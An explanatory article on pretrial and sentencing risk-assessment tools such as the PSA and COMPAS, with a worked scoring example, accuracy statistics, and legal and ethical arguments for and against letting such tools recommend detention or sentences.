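# Should AI systems ever recommend pretrial detention or sentencing outcomes?

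## How risk tools reach a recommendation for a judge

Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the accused person waits for trial at home or in jail. After a conviction, a judge chooses the sentence. In much of the United States and in some other countries, judges now see the output of a risk assessment tool before making one or both of these decisions. The tool is a formula that uses facts about a person, mainly age and criminal record, to calculate a score for the chance of a later event, such as a missed court date or a new arrest. Many courts attach a recommendation to the score, such as release, supervision, detention, or a type of sentence. The judge can depart from the recommendation, and lawyers and researchers call this an override.

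Statisticians derive a risk tool's score from records of past cases, but the recommendation usually comes from a table that local officials wrote. Someone can therefore trust the score and still object to the recommendation printed next to it.

### Bail and sentencing

The law presumes that a defendant at a bail hearing is innocent, so the judge may not use jail as a punishment at this stage and must decide mostly by prediction. In *Public Safety Assessment*, Arnold Ventures says the decision should depend on whether the defendant will show up for court and whether he or she will commit a crime before then. Arnold Ventures is the philanthropy behind the tool of that name, which this section explains below. The judge can release the defendant on recognizance, which means on a promise to return and without payment, impose supervision or money bail, or order pretrial detention. Someone who stays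 in jail because he cannot pay his bail is also in pretrial detention, even if no judge meant to hold him. American law treats release as the default. The Supreme Court called detention before trial the "carefully limited exception" in *United States v. Salerno*, as quoted by Alsdorf and Ireland (2021) in *Best Practices in Pretrial*, a presentation for officials in Dane County, Wisconsin.

A good forecast would cover most of what a bail judge has to decide, but only part of what a sentencing judge does. A sentencing judge must weigh future crime along with what the convicted person deserves for this crime, whether the sentence will deter other people, and whether it will help or hurt the person's chances of reform. A risk score bears on future crime and perhaps a little on reform. It doesn't measure what the person deserves, and sometimes it conflicts with that judgment. Youth, for example,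 raises a person's risk score, but many judges treat it as a reason for leniency.

### From nine facts to three scores

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is the easiest tool to follow because its developers publish the whole formula. Researchers working for the foundation that became Arnold Ventures built it from about 750,000 cases in more than 300 jurisdictions. Its nine factors are age and eight others drawn from the current charge and the person's record. It does not use race, gender, employment or education.

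The PSA uses these factors to produce three results. *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, a national initiative that trains courts to use the tool, defines each one. Failure to appear (FTA) is a missed pretrial hearing to which the court responds with a warrant or something similar. New criminal arrest (NCA) is any arrest during pretrial release, including one where the police only issue a citation. New violent criminal arrest (NVCA) is an arrest for a violent offense in the same period. These definitions are rougher than the legal questions. FTA treats a man who mixes up his court dates the same as one who leaves the country, and NCA and NVCA include arrests whether or not the person committed a crime.

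Staff fill in the factors from official records, never from interviews. Under the rules in Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022), they use only adult history and count violent convictions by charge, so one incident can add two convictions. A missed hearing still counts even if the court later dismissed the case. Software then adds up the points, and the same organization's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids scoring by hand.

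Hale, an invented defendant, is 30. The police arrest him for a theft serious enough that the law allows detention. He is already on release for a pending drug charge. He has one misdemeanor conviction, for which he served six months in jail. He missed one hearing last year and one four years ago.

| Factor | Hale | FTA points | NCA points | NVCA points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | 30 | – | 0 of 2 | – |
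| Current charge is violent | No | – | – | 0 of 2 |
| Violent charge and aged 20 or under | No | – | – | 0 of 1 |
| Another charge pending | Yes | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 1 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | Yes | – | 1 of 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | No | – | 0 of 1 | – |
| Prior conviction of either kind | Yes | 1 of 1 | – | 1 of 1 |
| Prior violent convictions | None | – | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
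| Missed hearings, past two years | One | 2 of 4 | 1 of 2 | – |
| Missed hearing, more than two years ago | Yes | 1 of 1 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to jail or prison | Yes | – | 2 of 2 | – |
| **Total points** | | **5 of 7** | **7 of 13** | **2 of 7** |
| **Result** | | **5 on a scale of 1 to 6** | **5 on a scale of 1 to 6** | **No flag** |

(The table has eleven rows of factors because the PSA splits off two sub-factors, one combining age with a violent charge and one merging the two kinds of conviction.)

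The last step converts points into results. Five or six FTA points give a result of 5, as do seven or eight NCA points. The violence result is "yes" at four points or more and "no" below that, so Hale's two points give a "no".

Nearly half of Hale's arrest score comes from the open drug charge, which nobody has proved. The violence flag can also rest on accusations alone. A 19-year-old with no convictions who faces a new assault charge while another charge is pending gets exactly four points, enough for the flag. Age matters a good deal too. If Hale were 22 with the same record, he would have nine NCA points and the top score of 6.

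### From a score to a recommendation

The decision framework, a local table, then converts the PSA scores into a recommendation for the judge. Hale's two 5s lead to different recommendations depending on where the police arrested him.

New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024) recommends releasing the defendant with electronic monitoring or home detention, plus contact with an officer by phone and in person every other week. Under the Montana Pretrial Advisory Committee's *Montana Pretrial Release Guide* (2021), he gets court reminders and a check-in at least twice a month, and the judge may add a money condition. The City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model*, an undated matrix, puts him at the highest of five risk levels, which calls for a detention hearing and, if the judge releases him, maximum supervision.

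Suppose Hale had missed one more hearing last year, raising his FTA score from 5 to 6. New Jersey's recommendation would change to "No Release Recommended," but Montana's would stay the same.

These differences come from local policy choices, not from the statistics. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* describes how a local team, usually including judges, prosecutors, defense lawyers and jail staff, fills in each box with what its members would typically want for a person with those scores. A new team has to do this before it knows how often people with each score succeed on pretrial release in its own county. Montana's committee notes that its conditions also reflect how members chose to allocate pretrial resources. *Pretrial Decision-Making Matrices* (Lowder, Kamara and Kent, 2023) points out that researchers have paid little attention to how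 local courts put these tools into practice.

Some recommendations bypass the score. In New Jersey, a charge of murder or of certain firearms offenses produces "No Release Recommended" whatever the PSA result, because state law favors that outcome. Other weapons charges raise the recommendation by one step. "No Release Recommended" may therefore reflect a forecast, the legislature's view of a crime, or both. The charge is added back in partly because someone accused of a first-degree violent offense who has no record scores very low on the PSA, and few local officials want a table that recommends releasing that person without conditions.

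The PSA's backers now oppose tables that recommend detention. The early sites, after 2013, all used decision frameworks that could recommend it. In 2018 Arnold Ventures replaced them with a "release conditions matrix," which a judge consults only after deciding to release someone. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Responsible Use of the PSA* urges courts to drop the older design, mainly because detention legally requires a hearing with strong procedural protections, which a score cannot replace. It also opposes money bail in the tables, automatic increases for serious charges, and red or orange boxes, since those colors alarm judges about people who will mostly do fine. New Jersey's framework of November 2024 still has the detention recommendation, the automatic increases and the red boxes.

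The initiative avoids the word "recommendation." It calls the entries in the newer matrix "presumptive" conditions, a starting point for the judge. The change in wording probably makes little difference in a courtroom, because the *PSA Scoring App*, the software that produces the judge's report, includes the local matrix, so the judge still sees a proposed level of supervision alongside the scores. A higher arrest score typically brings more monitoring, even though, by the initiative's own account, studies have failed to show that pretrial monitoring reduces arrests.

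All these documents leave the final decision to the judge. The Orleans Parish Criminal District Court's *Public Safety Assessment Bench Card* (2024) describes the matrix as an additional tool and tells judges to rely on the circumstances of the arrest, their knowledge of the law and their discretion.

### COMPAS, and how many courts use such tools

COMPAS, the other famous American tool, is a commercial product that courts and prison systems have used for bail, sentencing and corrections. It became famous through a dispute over its error rates for Black and white defendants. Its maker, Equivant (formerly Northpointe), publishes little about how it works. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, reports that outsiders who tried to reconstruct COMPAS found something close to a weighted sum.

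Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that most risk tools in use rely on older statistical methods rather than machine learning, although people routinely call them AI. The PSA's developers appear to have fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the odds of a yes-or-no outcome, and rounded the results to whole points. The reviewers could identify only one working system built on more advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. They suggest that with so few inputs (age, record, pending charges and so on), there may be little hidden pattern for a complicated model to find. A complicated model is also harder to explain to a judge.

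Risk tools are widely used, at least before trial. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Implementing the PSA* lists four entire states (Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah) and 148 counties and cities elsewhere, three of which began in 2026. The populations on the list add up to about 94 million, more than a quarter of the country. Other places have their own tools. Federal courts use the PTRA. New York City has an eight-factor assessment that ends in a release recommendation. The New York City Criminal Justice Agency's *Updating the Data* (2026) announced in March that the agency had updated the figures behind that assessment. Petis (2026), of the R Street Institute, a think tank, counts 23 states besides Hawaii whose bail laws include pretrial risk assessment.

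Counts that cover every pretrial tool are older. Around 2020, Mapping Pretrial Injustice's *National Tools* reported that over 60% of the US population lived in places that used one. The Appeal's *New data suggests risk assessment tools have little impact on pretrial incarceration*, an article about the same database, reported that about a third of counties used one. The two figures are consistent if the counties that adopted tools were the large ones. In a 2019 survey by the Pretrial Justice Institute, two out of three counties reported using a tool, and nearly three in four used it in deciding whether to release or detain people, which the institute classed as misuse.

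### Reading the accuracy figures

Arguments about whether these scores are any good lean on a few statistical terms, and it is easy to mix them up.

AUC measures how well a tool ranks people by risk. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffends has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Suppose a court releases seven people and two of them reoffend. Those two had scores of 5 and 3, and the other five had 4, 4, 4, 2 and 1. There are ten ways to pair a reoffender with a non-reoffender. The reoffender who scored 5 has the higher score in all five of their pairs, and the one who scored 3 has it in only two, so the AUC is 7 out of 10, or 0.7. Most studies of pretrial tools find AUCs near 0.7.

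A tool can rank people well and still be wrong about how risky any of them are, since doubling every predicted probability would leave the AUC untouched. Calibration is the check on that. It means agreement between predicted and actual rates: of 200 people given a 20% risk, about 40 should go on to reoffend. Montana's guide happens to contain a real test, because it prints the state's own results beside those from the places where researchers developed the PSA. Here is the share of released people with a new arrest, for each NCA score:

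| NCA score | Original PSA sites | Montana, 2018–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 7% |
| 2 | 15% | 13% |
| 3 | 22% | 20% |
| 4 | 32% | 25% |
| 5 | 45% | 33% |
| 6 | 53% | 35% |

In Montana, higher scores still go with higher rearrest rates, but the rates differ from the original figures, most of all for the people a judge would think hardest about. A Montana judge who relied on the original figures would think that a person with a 6 was more likely than not to be arrested again, when the local rate was about one in three. For Hale, the difference is between 45% and 33%. These percentages describe groups, and Multnomah County, Oregon, cautions judges that a pretrial assessment does not give the actual probability that a single person will miss court or be arrested. The figures also cover only people whom judges released. Nobody knows what the people in detention would have done, a gap researchers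 call the selective labels problem.

To turn a risk scale into an action, someone has to choose a threshold, the score at which "high risk" begins. Suppose that police later arrest 30 of 1,000 released people for violence. The tool flags 15 of those 30 as high risk, along with 100 of the other 970, so 15 of its 115 flags, or 13%, are correct. The false positive rate is the share of people not later arrested for violence whom the tool flags, which here is 100 out of 970, or about 10%. About 87% of the flags are wrong in this example, although a 10% false positive rate could be misread as meaning that only 10% are.

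The flag is still informative. Of the 885 people without one, only 15 are arrested for violence, which is under 2%, so a flagged person is nearly eight times as likely to be arrested for violence. Defenders of the tool will cite that ratio, critics will cite the 13%, and both will be correct. Plain accuracy, the share of all predictions that come true, is of little use to either side, because this flag is right about 88.5% of people and a tool that never flagged anyone would be right about 97%.

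Lowering the threshold catches more of the 30 and marks more of everyone else. If it now catches 24 and marks 300 others, the court has foreseen nine more violent arrests and marked 200 more people who would have hurt nobody. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad one thinks a wrongful detention is compared with a crime that detention would have stopped. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice of threshold normative, which seems right because no amount of data can settle it. Every recommendation involves such a choice, whether or not the officials who wrote the table thought of it that way.

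### Tools that propose the sentence

Other tools recommend a sentence instead of producing a risk score. Some base it on the sentences judges gave in similar past cases, and language models can now suggest a prison term from a description of the case. These recommendations are harder to check than a prediction that someone will miss court, because no later event shows that four years was the right sentence and three was wrong. They are usually compared with other judges' sentences, so whatever was wrong with those sentences carries over.

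Some critics hold that no tool should recommend detention or a sentence to a judge, however accurate it becomes. Others accept a tool's recommendations as advice, provided that a judge hears the case and makes the decision. Still others think judges override good recommendations too often, and that the tool should carry more weight than the judge.

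## The case against any such recommendation

Better engineering might resolve some complaints about risk tools, such as secret formulas or poor forecasts. People who would bar all recommendations need objections that apply even to an accurate tool that is open to inspection, and they have several. Some object to giving judges a score at all, while others object to jailing anyone based on a prediction, whoever makes it. The second kind of objection would also apply to much of what judges did before they had scores.

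### Jailed for what other people did

Hale, the invented defendant discussed earlier, had an arrest score of 5, which went with a rearrest rate of about one in three in Montana. Nobody can say whether he would be among that third. A critic of the score argues that the state may take away a person's liberty only for reasons that are about him, while a risk score records how often other people who shared a few of his traits got into trouble. On this view, a judge who jails Hale because of his score is holding him responsible for what other people did.

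Starr (2014), in *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination*, made the legal argument against sentencing guided by risk scores, which courts in at least twenty states then used in some or all cases. Besides criminal history, the scores often counted gender, age, marital status, employment and education. Starr cited Supreme Court decisions on gender and on poor defendants, under which the government may not justify unequal treatment by a generalization about a group, even a statistically sound one. She also pointed out that a model can estimate a group's average reoffending rate fairly well and still do only modestly better than chance at predicting what one member will do.

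Starr opposes using demographic, socioeconomic, family and neighborhood factors to decide whether and for how long someone goes to prison, but she favors using data in criminal justice more generally. Age is the only such factor in the PSA. To condemn the PSA as well, a critic has to argue that even a defendant's own record should not count against him if the weight given to it is based on other people's behavior.

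The problem with that wider claim is that judges make predictions even without a tool. A judge who sees Hale's missed hearings and decides that he will probably miss another is also generalizing from other defendants, but only from those she remembers. Removing the tool would leave judges still predicting, with less of the prediction recorded. The legal scholar Yoav Sapir makes a similar argument in *Against Prevention?*, which responds to Bernard Harcourt's *Against Prediction* (2007), a leading attack on statistical prediction in policing and sentencing. Sapir accepts much of Harcourt's critique but argues that it applies just as well to predictions that people make by their own judgment.

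The critic's one decent answer is that a judge can hear that Hale missed last year's hearing because he was in the hospital, while the PSA cannot take that into account. But this is a reason to hold a proper hearing, which a court can do with the score available. Once the formula excludes gender and poverty, the argument for treating defendants as individuals is mostly an objection to jailing people based on predictions, rather than to the tool in particular.

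### Punishment and blame

At sentencing, critics can argue that offenders should get the punishment their crime deserves. The facts that raise a risk score often have nothing to do with how bad the crime was, and some of them, such as youth, make the offender less to blame. Some of the instruments Starr criticized also counted family background or the neighborhood a person came from, which defense lawyers ordinarily cite as grounds for mercy. A system that follows the score will therefore sometimes recommend the longer sentence for the less guilty of two people.

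Starr ran a small experiment that shows how this could happen. Her subjects read about two fictional defendants who had committed slightly different versions of the same crime, and half also saw risk scores. Subjects without scores gave the longer sentence to the defendant whose conduct looked worse, while those with scores gave it to the one with the higher risk score, although the facts suggested he was less culpable. The effect was large, but Starr calls the result tentative and accepts that judges in real cases might act differently.

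Harcourt's longer-run worry is that actuarial methods bias people's idea of just punishment, which Moskos, a sociologist who reviewed the book, lists among its main points. Once prediction is easy and looks rigorous, officials may come to think that the purpose of a sentence is to prevent the next crime. This is hard to test because American criminal justice was already turning toward locking people up for prevention in the late twentieth century, so the tools may be a result of that change as much as a cause.

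The usual reply is that sentencing has never been about desert alone. Many people who care about desert think it sets only a range, say two to four years for a certain burglary, within which a judge may consider risk. On this view, nobody is wronged when a score cuts a low-risk burglar's sentence from three years to two. Progressive reformers backed the scores partly because they hoped to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. The reply does show that risk can have some place in sentencing, but a burglar who still gets three years for an equally bad burglary can object that he is serving an extra year because he was scored as a higher risk.

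Starr points out that a judge who wants to reduce crime needs to know how a sentence will change the person's risk of reoffending, and the score doesn't measure that. This problem would remain even if the scores were perfect. Suppose one man has a 50% chance of reoffending whether he gets probation or a short jail term. Another has a 30% chance on probation but 45% after jail, because he would lose his job. The first man has the higher score, but the judge's choice affects only the second man's risk.

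The desert argument is an objection to basing a sentence on any prediction of future crime, whether it is a judge's private guess or a formula's output. It does not apply to a tool that proposes a sentence from the facts of the offense and ignores risk. It also does not directly apply to bail hearings, where nobody has yet proved that the defendant committed a crime.

### Detention for danger before trial

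Until the 1960s, the official purpose of American bail law was to get people to trial, though judges often set bail that a defendant couldn't pay if they thought him dangerous. *Dangerous Defendants* (Mayson, 2018) recounts how 34 states changed their laws between 1968 and 1984 to allow detention or strict release conditions for defendants considered dangerous. Congress did the same for the federal courts with the Bail Reform Act of 1984.

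The U.S. Supreme Court ruled on a challenge to that act in *United States v. Salerno* (1987). Prosecutors said that Anthony Salerno was the boss of the Genovese crime family and asked a court to hold him before trial as a danger to the public. They relied mostly on wiretapped conversations and offered two witnesses who would say he had taken part in murder conspiracies. The trial judge detained him, but an appeals court struck down the part of the act that allowed this, reasoning that criminal law holds people to account for what they have done, not for what they may do. The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. It classed the detention as regulation, not punishment, because Congress meant to prevent crime by people on release and had kept the power within limits. The act covered only serious charges, gave the defendant a prompt hearing with the right to testify and cross-examine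 witnesses, and required clear and convincing evidence of danger.

American courts have therefore rejected the argument that the Constitution forbids preventive detention outright. But the decision is narrower than its reputation suggests. The Court held only that the act was not invalid in every case, and Mayson notes that the Court never specified how high a risk must be to justify detention. Prosecutors had also presented evidence about Salerno himself. A high score is much weaker grounds for jailing someone, yet Mayson reported in 2018 that New Jersey's new rules authorized detention on the tool's recommendation alone.

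She mainly asks whether being accused of a crime makes a person a special case. She imagines a state that checks the records of everyone who visits the Department of Motor Vehicles and briefly locks up anyone with at least a 16% chance of arrest in the next six months. Most people would find this outrageous. Yet 16% is the six-month rearrest rate for defendants whom a Florida pretrial tool classed as high risk. An early evaluation in Kentucky put the chance of a violent rearrest within six months at 8.6% for people with the PSA's violence flag. If risks of this size don't justify jailing a driver, something about the criminal charge has to justify jailing a defendant who poses the same risk.

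Mayson considers possible reasons for detaining a defendant but not an equally dangerous person who hasn't been charged. A charge is evidence of danger, but it can't distinguish two people whose total risk is already equal. The argument that a defendant has forfeited some protection because he has probably committed a crime is weak, since fewer than 70% of felony arrests lead to a conviction, and courts normally require proof beyond a reasonable doubt before the state may take someone's liberty because he is guilty. A defender of the practice can answer that police already arrest people on probable cause. Mayson responds that an arrest serves the prosecution of the crime charged, while this kind of detention is meant to prevent some other crime that hasn't happened.

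Keeping someone in custody also costs less than detaining someone who is free. In one of Mayson's worked examples, this saving lowers the risk of aggravated assault at which the benefits of detention match its costs from about 34.4% to 33.6%. That would change the outcome for very few people. Pretrial detention also leads some defendants to plead guilty only because they are in jail, a harm the driver would never face.

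Sandra Mayson's "Dangerous Defendants" concludes that the state has no more authority to restrain a defendant for dangerousness than to restrain an equally dangerous person who faces no charge. Mayson calls this the parity principle and presents it as an unmet challenge rather than a proof. The argument doesn't apply to a recommendation based only on the risk of a missed court date, because a person who faces no charge has no trial to flee from.

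Parity does not rule out preventive detention either. American law already allows quarantine and the commitment of some dangerous people who face no charge, and Mayson thinks that a high enough risk can justify detaining anyone. She would set the minimum at a substantial risk of serious violent crime within six months. By that standard, a judge could not detain Hale as dangerous because of his score of 5 for new arrests, since almost any arrest counts toward that score and he has no violence flag. A judge without a tool would be just as wrong to jail him on a hunch that he would steal again. Mayson's argument is about detention, and she would keep the tools but have them report a percentage chance of arrest for serious violence instead of a "high risk" label.

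### An air of science

The objection specific to the tool is that it makes detention seem more legitimate. Jailing someone whom the law presumes innocent ought to make a judge uneasy. A score from a scientific-looking instrument relieves that unease, and a defense lawyer may find it harder to dispute than a hunch. County officials who have just installed such a system also have less reason to ask why the county jails so many people. On this view, the tool can entrench detention even if every score is right. The argument depends on how people react to scores, and Starr's experiment is modest evidence that they give more weight to risk once someone has scored it.

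Civil rights groups made risk tools a public issue in July 2018, when a coalition announced a shared statement against adopting them as a substitute for ending money bail (Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, *More than 100 Civil Rights, Digital Justice, and Community-Based Organizations Raise Concerns*). Not all the signers insisted on a ban, and the statement included principles for courts that used the tools anyway. The Leadership Conference's *Civil Rights, Digital, Community Groups Raise Serious Concerns About California Proposed Rules* describes how groups later asked California to write such safeguards into its rules, including a provision on the gap between what the tools predict and what matters legally. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation (2018), now Arnold Ventures, replied to the 2018 statement on July 31 that risk assessment had a valuable role in reducing unjust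 detention.

The Pretrial Justice Institute's change of mind probably carried more weight, because the institute had promoted the tools for years. It had always opposed using them to decide on detention. In its *Updated Position on Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* (February 2020), it also rejected them for setting release conditions such as curfews and electronic monitoring. Its main reason was that the data reflect structural racism, but it also said that where reform had worked, the cause was local officials' commitment to jailing fewer people, whatever tool they used. In *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (November 2020), the institute complained that the tools label people "risky" even when their odds of success are high. It still supported detention hearings for a limited number of serious charges, so it objected to the tools more than to detention itself. After reversals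 like this one, Desmarais, Monahan and Austin defended the tools in *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2022).

California's vote on risk assessment doesn't clearly support either side. In 2018 the state enacted SB 10, which would have replaced money bail with risk assessment. The bail bond industry, which stood to lose its business, forced a referendum, and in November 2020 about 56% of voters rejected the law, listed as Proposition 25. Human Rights Watch also opposed it, because it distrusted the risk tools. Voters may have rejected the law because they supported money bail, feared crime or disliked algorithms, and the vote total doesn't distinguish these reasons. The result kept money bail in place, which the civil rights groups did not want.

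The best reply to the legitimacy argument is that having to state the risk as a number can also make detention harder to defend. A judge can call a defendant "dangerous" without saying more, but if she has to say that she is jailing him over an 8% chance of a violent arrest, she admits, as Mayson observes, that the feared crime is highly unlikely. Mayson also found that most tools didn't emphasize that percentage or pass it on to judges. So the argument is strong against a red box marked "No Release Recommended" and much weaker against a plain percentage with no advice attached.

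### A proposed ban in India

On November 28, 2026, D. Y. Chandrachud, a former Chief Justice of India, told a law and technology summit that courts must not decide bail or other questions of liberty on probability scores. Jha's *Bail can't be based on probability scores* reports that this was one of five tests he set for AI in court, and that he said a tool failing any of them has no place there. "The decision and the reasons for it must belong to the judge," he said, according to Prokerala's *AI best suited for routine court work, not deciding cases* (2026). That principle alone doesn't justify a ban, since a judge could adopt a score as one of her own reasons. He also needs the premise that a probability is the wrong kind of reason for taking away someone's liberty.

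The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026), a draft that a committee of the court published for comment in June, would impose a similar ban. Courts could not use AI to score anyone's risk of flight or reoffending, or to assess eligibility for bail, and no authority could grant an exception. The draft would still allow AI output on sentencing questions as advice, provided that a judge evaluates it independently. A prison term is usually a graver matter than bail, but the stricter rule for bail makes sense if the objection is to prediction, because advice on a sentence can rest on the crime alone. However, the draft covers only AI, so a judge who expects an accused man to offend again could still refuse him bail for that reason.

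## The case for advice, with the judge deciding

India's draft rules would let AI advise on sentences but not on bail. Most courts and legislatures that have dealt with risk tools also allow advice at bail hearings, as long as a judge decides. Someone who holds this position has to think that judges who see a tool's output will on the whole decide better than judges who don't, but not that the tool is wiser than the judge.

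### What the tool adds and what the judge adds

A first bail hearing often lasts only a few minutes. Hale, the invented defendant with two missed hearings and an open drug charge, has a record spread over several files, and a hurried judge could easily overlook part of it. With a risk tool, staff look up the same facts about every defendant, and software weighs them in the same way. Judges in neighboring courtrooms may still disagree about Hale, but they will be working from the same record.

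Supporters also hope the tools will keep people out of jail. Slobogin (2024), a law professor, writes that in theory they could reduce the number of people in jail before trial and in prison after conviction, shorten sentences for low-risk offenders, and improve the use of treatment programs. A judge who can't tell low-risk defendants from high-risk ones, and who worries that someone she releases will commit a crime, will tend to jail too many of both. If she learns that a defendant has Montana's lowest arrest score, and that about 93% of released people with that score had no new arrest, she has a reason to release him even if the charge sounds alarming. She can also cite that figure to explain her decision if he is arrested again.

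Slobogin doubts that sentencing can achieve all this under present law. Most states use determinate sentencing, in which the court fixes the prison term at the outset and a parole board has little or no power to shorten it. He argues that states would have to change that system dramatically, because a low score does little to help someone whose term the law has already set.

The judge can consider facts the formula leaves out, such as Hale's excuse for a missed hearing or signs that the drug charge is about to fail. She can also reject a number that doesn't persuade her. In a 2006 Canadian case, *R v B.H.D.*, prosecutors relied on a statistical tool that put an offender's chance of reoffending at 70%, while a human expert put it at 52%. The court found that nobody had proved the tool relevant and reliable, and gave its result no weight. The Ontario Bar Association's *Law Commission of Ontario*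 (2025), a submission on AI in sentencing, says the tool greatly overstated the risk, though the expert may have been wrong instead.

All of this depends on somebody telling the judge the missing facts. At sentencing, the defendant has a lawyer, and evidence has to meet a minimum standard of reliability. American courts have often held first bail hearings without a defense lawyer, and the rules of evidence don't apply at those hearings. So the claim that the judge will correct the tool is less convincing before trial than at sentencing.

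The remaining argument is about who answers for the result. A judge can give reasons, a higher court can reverse her, and in many states voters can remove her. Nobody can do any of this to a formula, and the local officials who filled in the decision framework are not in the courtroom. (Whether having the last word makes her morally responsible, as opposed to legally answerable, is a harder question.)

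These benefits conflict. Each time a judge departs from the recommendation because of something she has heard, she gives up a little of the consistency the tool was supposed to bring. That is worthwhile if her reasons are good, but if they are mostly noise, the court's decisions will be about as inconsistent as they were before it bought the tool.

### Any recommendation, release only, or scores alone

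People who agree that the judge should decide still disagree about what the tool may show her. Some would let it recommend anything, including detention. Others would let it recommend only release or diversion (sending someone to treatment or a program instead of jail). Still others would let it provide a score but no recommendation.

If Hale had missed one more hearing, he would get "No Release Recommended" in New Jersey, which allows any recommendation. Under a one-way rule, the judge would see no recommendation. Under a score-only rule, she would see his scores or, better, the percentages behind them.

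The case for allowing any recommendation, including detention, is that all of them rest on the same data. If a tool is reliable enough to support releasing the people it rates lowest-risk, it seems odd to withhold what it implies about those it rates highest. Judges also need the most help with difficult cases, and they can still release Hale if the tool recommends detention.

Defenders of one-way advice answer that the two possible mistakes harm different people. If a judge follows a mistaken recommendation to detain, she harms a defendant who would have come to court and hurt nobody. If she follows a mistaken recommendation to release, the victim is whoever the defendant goes on to harm. The state itself locks up the harmless defendant because of a false prediction about him, whereas it has at most failed to prevent a robbery that a released defendant commits. Criminal law already treats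 wronging someone as worse than failing to protect someone, which is largely why prosecutors have to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt.

Mistaken release is also more likely to be noticed than needless detention, which leaves no trace. A robbery by a man on release may be in the news the next day. Judges therefore have a reason to favor jail even without a tool, and advice that can only favor release counteracts that. If judges turn out to follow recommendations too readily, one-way advice at least limits the harm to defendants.

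In the earlier example of a violence flag, recommendations to release would also be wrong less often than recommendations to detain. Recommending release for everyone without a flag would be a mistake for 15 of 885 people, while recommending detention for everyone with one would be a mistake for 100 of 115. Forecasts for people with low scores may also be more reliable in new places. In Montana, the PSA's original rearrest figure held up for the lowest arrest score but was far too high for the highest.

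A crime victim could fairly object to the one-way rule. If a man assaults her after a court released him on a tool's advice, it is a poor answer to say that the state merely failed to prevent it, since protecting people is part of the state's job. The objection gets stronger as the risk rises, and at a 60% chance of serious violence it would be hard to justify a tool that made no recommendation. But the rule doesn't stop the judge from detaining anyone. The prosecutor can still ask for detention and present evidence about this defendant, though he has to argue for it without a printed recommendation to support him.

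A more practical problem is that a judge can infer risk from the tool's silence. Suppose that police would rearrest 20 of every 100 defendants if the court released them all, and that the tool recommends release for 70. If police would rearrest 8 of those 70, they would also rearrest 12 of the other 30, or 40%. A judge who knows how the tool works will treat the lack of a recommendation as a warning. One-way advice therefore also pushes judges toward detention, more than its defenders might like, although a judge can hardly cite the tool's silence as her reason for jailing someone.

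The PSA's current guidance resembles one-way advice in that it opposes recommending detention. But the newer matrix doesn't recommend release either, because the judge consults it only after deciding to release someone. It proposes conditions that get stricter as the scores rise, so a mistake can still put the defendant on an ankle monitor.

The argument for giving the judge only a risk score is that choosing the level of risk that justifies detention is a moral and legal judgment, which should belong to the judge rather than to a committee that met before the arrest. The drawback is that judges will choose different levels. One may detain at a 30% risk and another only at 50%, and neither has to disclose that threshold, whereas the public can at least criticize a committee's table. A score of "five out of six" can also sound worse than the one-in-three chance it represents, so anyone who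 favors giving judges only scores should want them expressed as percentages.

Courts can rely heavily on risk scores even where nobody doubts that the judge decides. The Blavatnik School of Government's *United Kingdom* describes OASys, a British system that produces these scores by combining professional judgment with prediction algorithms. The scores inform decisions on bail, sentencing and the type of prison someone goes to. Staff completed 9,420 assessments in one week, according to figures from January 2025.

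### The Model Penal Code

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors that drafts model laws, considered risk tools when it revised the sentencing part of its Model Penal Code. It approved the revision in 2017. The original code inspired legislation in 40 states, according to Reitz and Klingele (2019), the law professors who led the drafting of the revision.

The code begins by limiting how much a prediction can affect a sentence. Lewis, who writes on criminal punishment, explains that it adopts Norval Morris's theory of "limiting retributivism," in which desert sets a range and risk may move the sentence only within it. Lewis also quotes the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Jurek v. Texas*, a 1976 death penalty case, that any sentencing authority "must predict a convicted person's probable future conduct." The drafters accepted that prediction would happen anyway and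 tried to limit its effect.

The code's section on risk (numbered 6B.09 in the drafts) directs a state's sentencing commission to develop statistical instruments that estimate offenders' risk. The commission may build them into its sentencing guidelines once they prove reliable enough, and risk can then count for or against the offender. Another provision, which can only lead to a more lenient sentence, directs the commission to look for ways to identify offenders of unusually low risk who face a presumptive or even a mandatory prison term. The judge may then impose a shorter term or a sentence in the community, but doesn't have to.

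*Punishing Risk* (2018), an article in the *Georgetown Law Journal*, criticizes the institute for endorsing risk tools at sentencing at all. The developers of the existing tools explicitly warned that they had not designed them to help decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The code partly answers this by telling each commission to develop instruments for sentencing instead of borrowing one built for another purpose. But states may not do this. Lewis notes that many already require sentencing officials to use risk tools, and an existing tool is cheaper than a new one.

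### What the laws require of the human

The European Union's AI Act (2024) classifies most such tools as high-risk, so they are legal but subject to extra duties. Annex III, which lists high-risk uses, covers systems that help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. It also covers systems that law enforcement authorities use to assess the risk that a person will offend or reoffend, if the assessment is not based solely on profiling.

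Article 14 deals with human oversight. The company that makes a high-risk system has to design it so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when other information shows it to be wrong;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output;
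- intervene in its operation or stop it.

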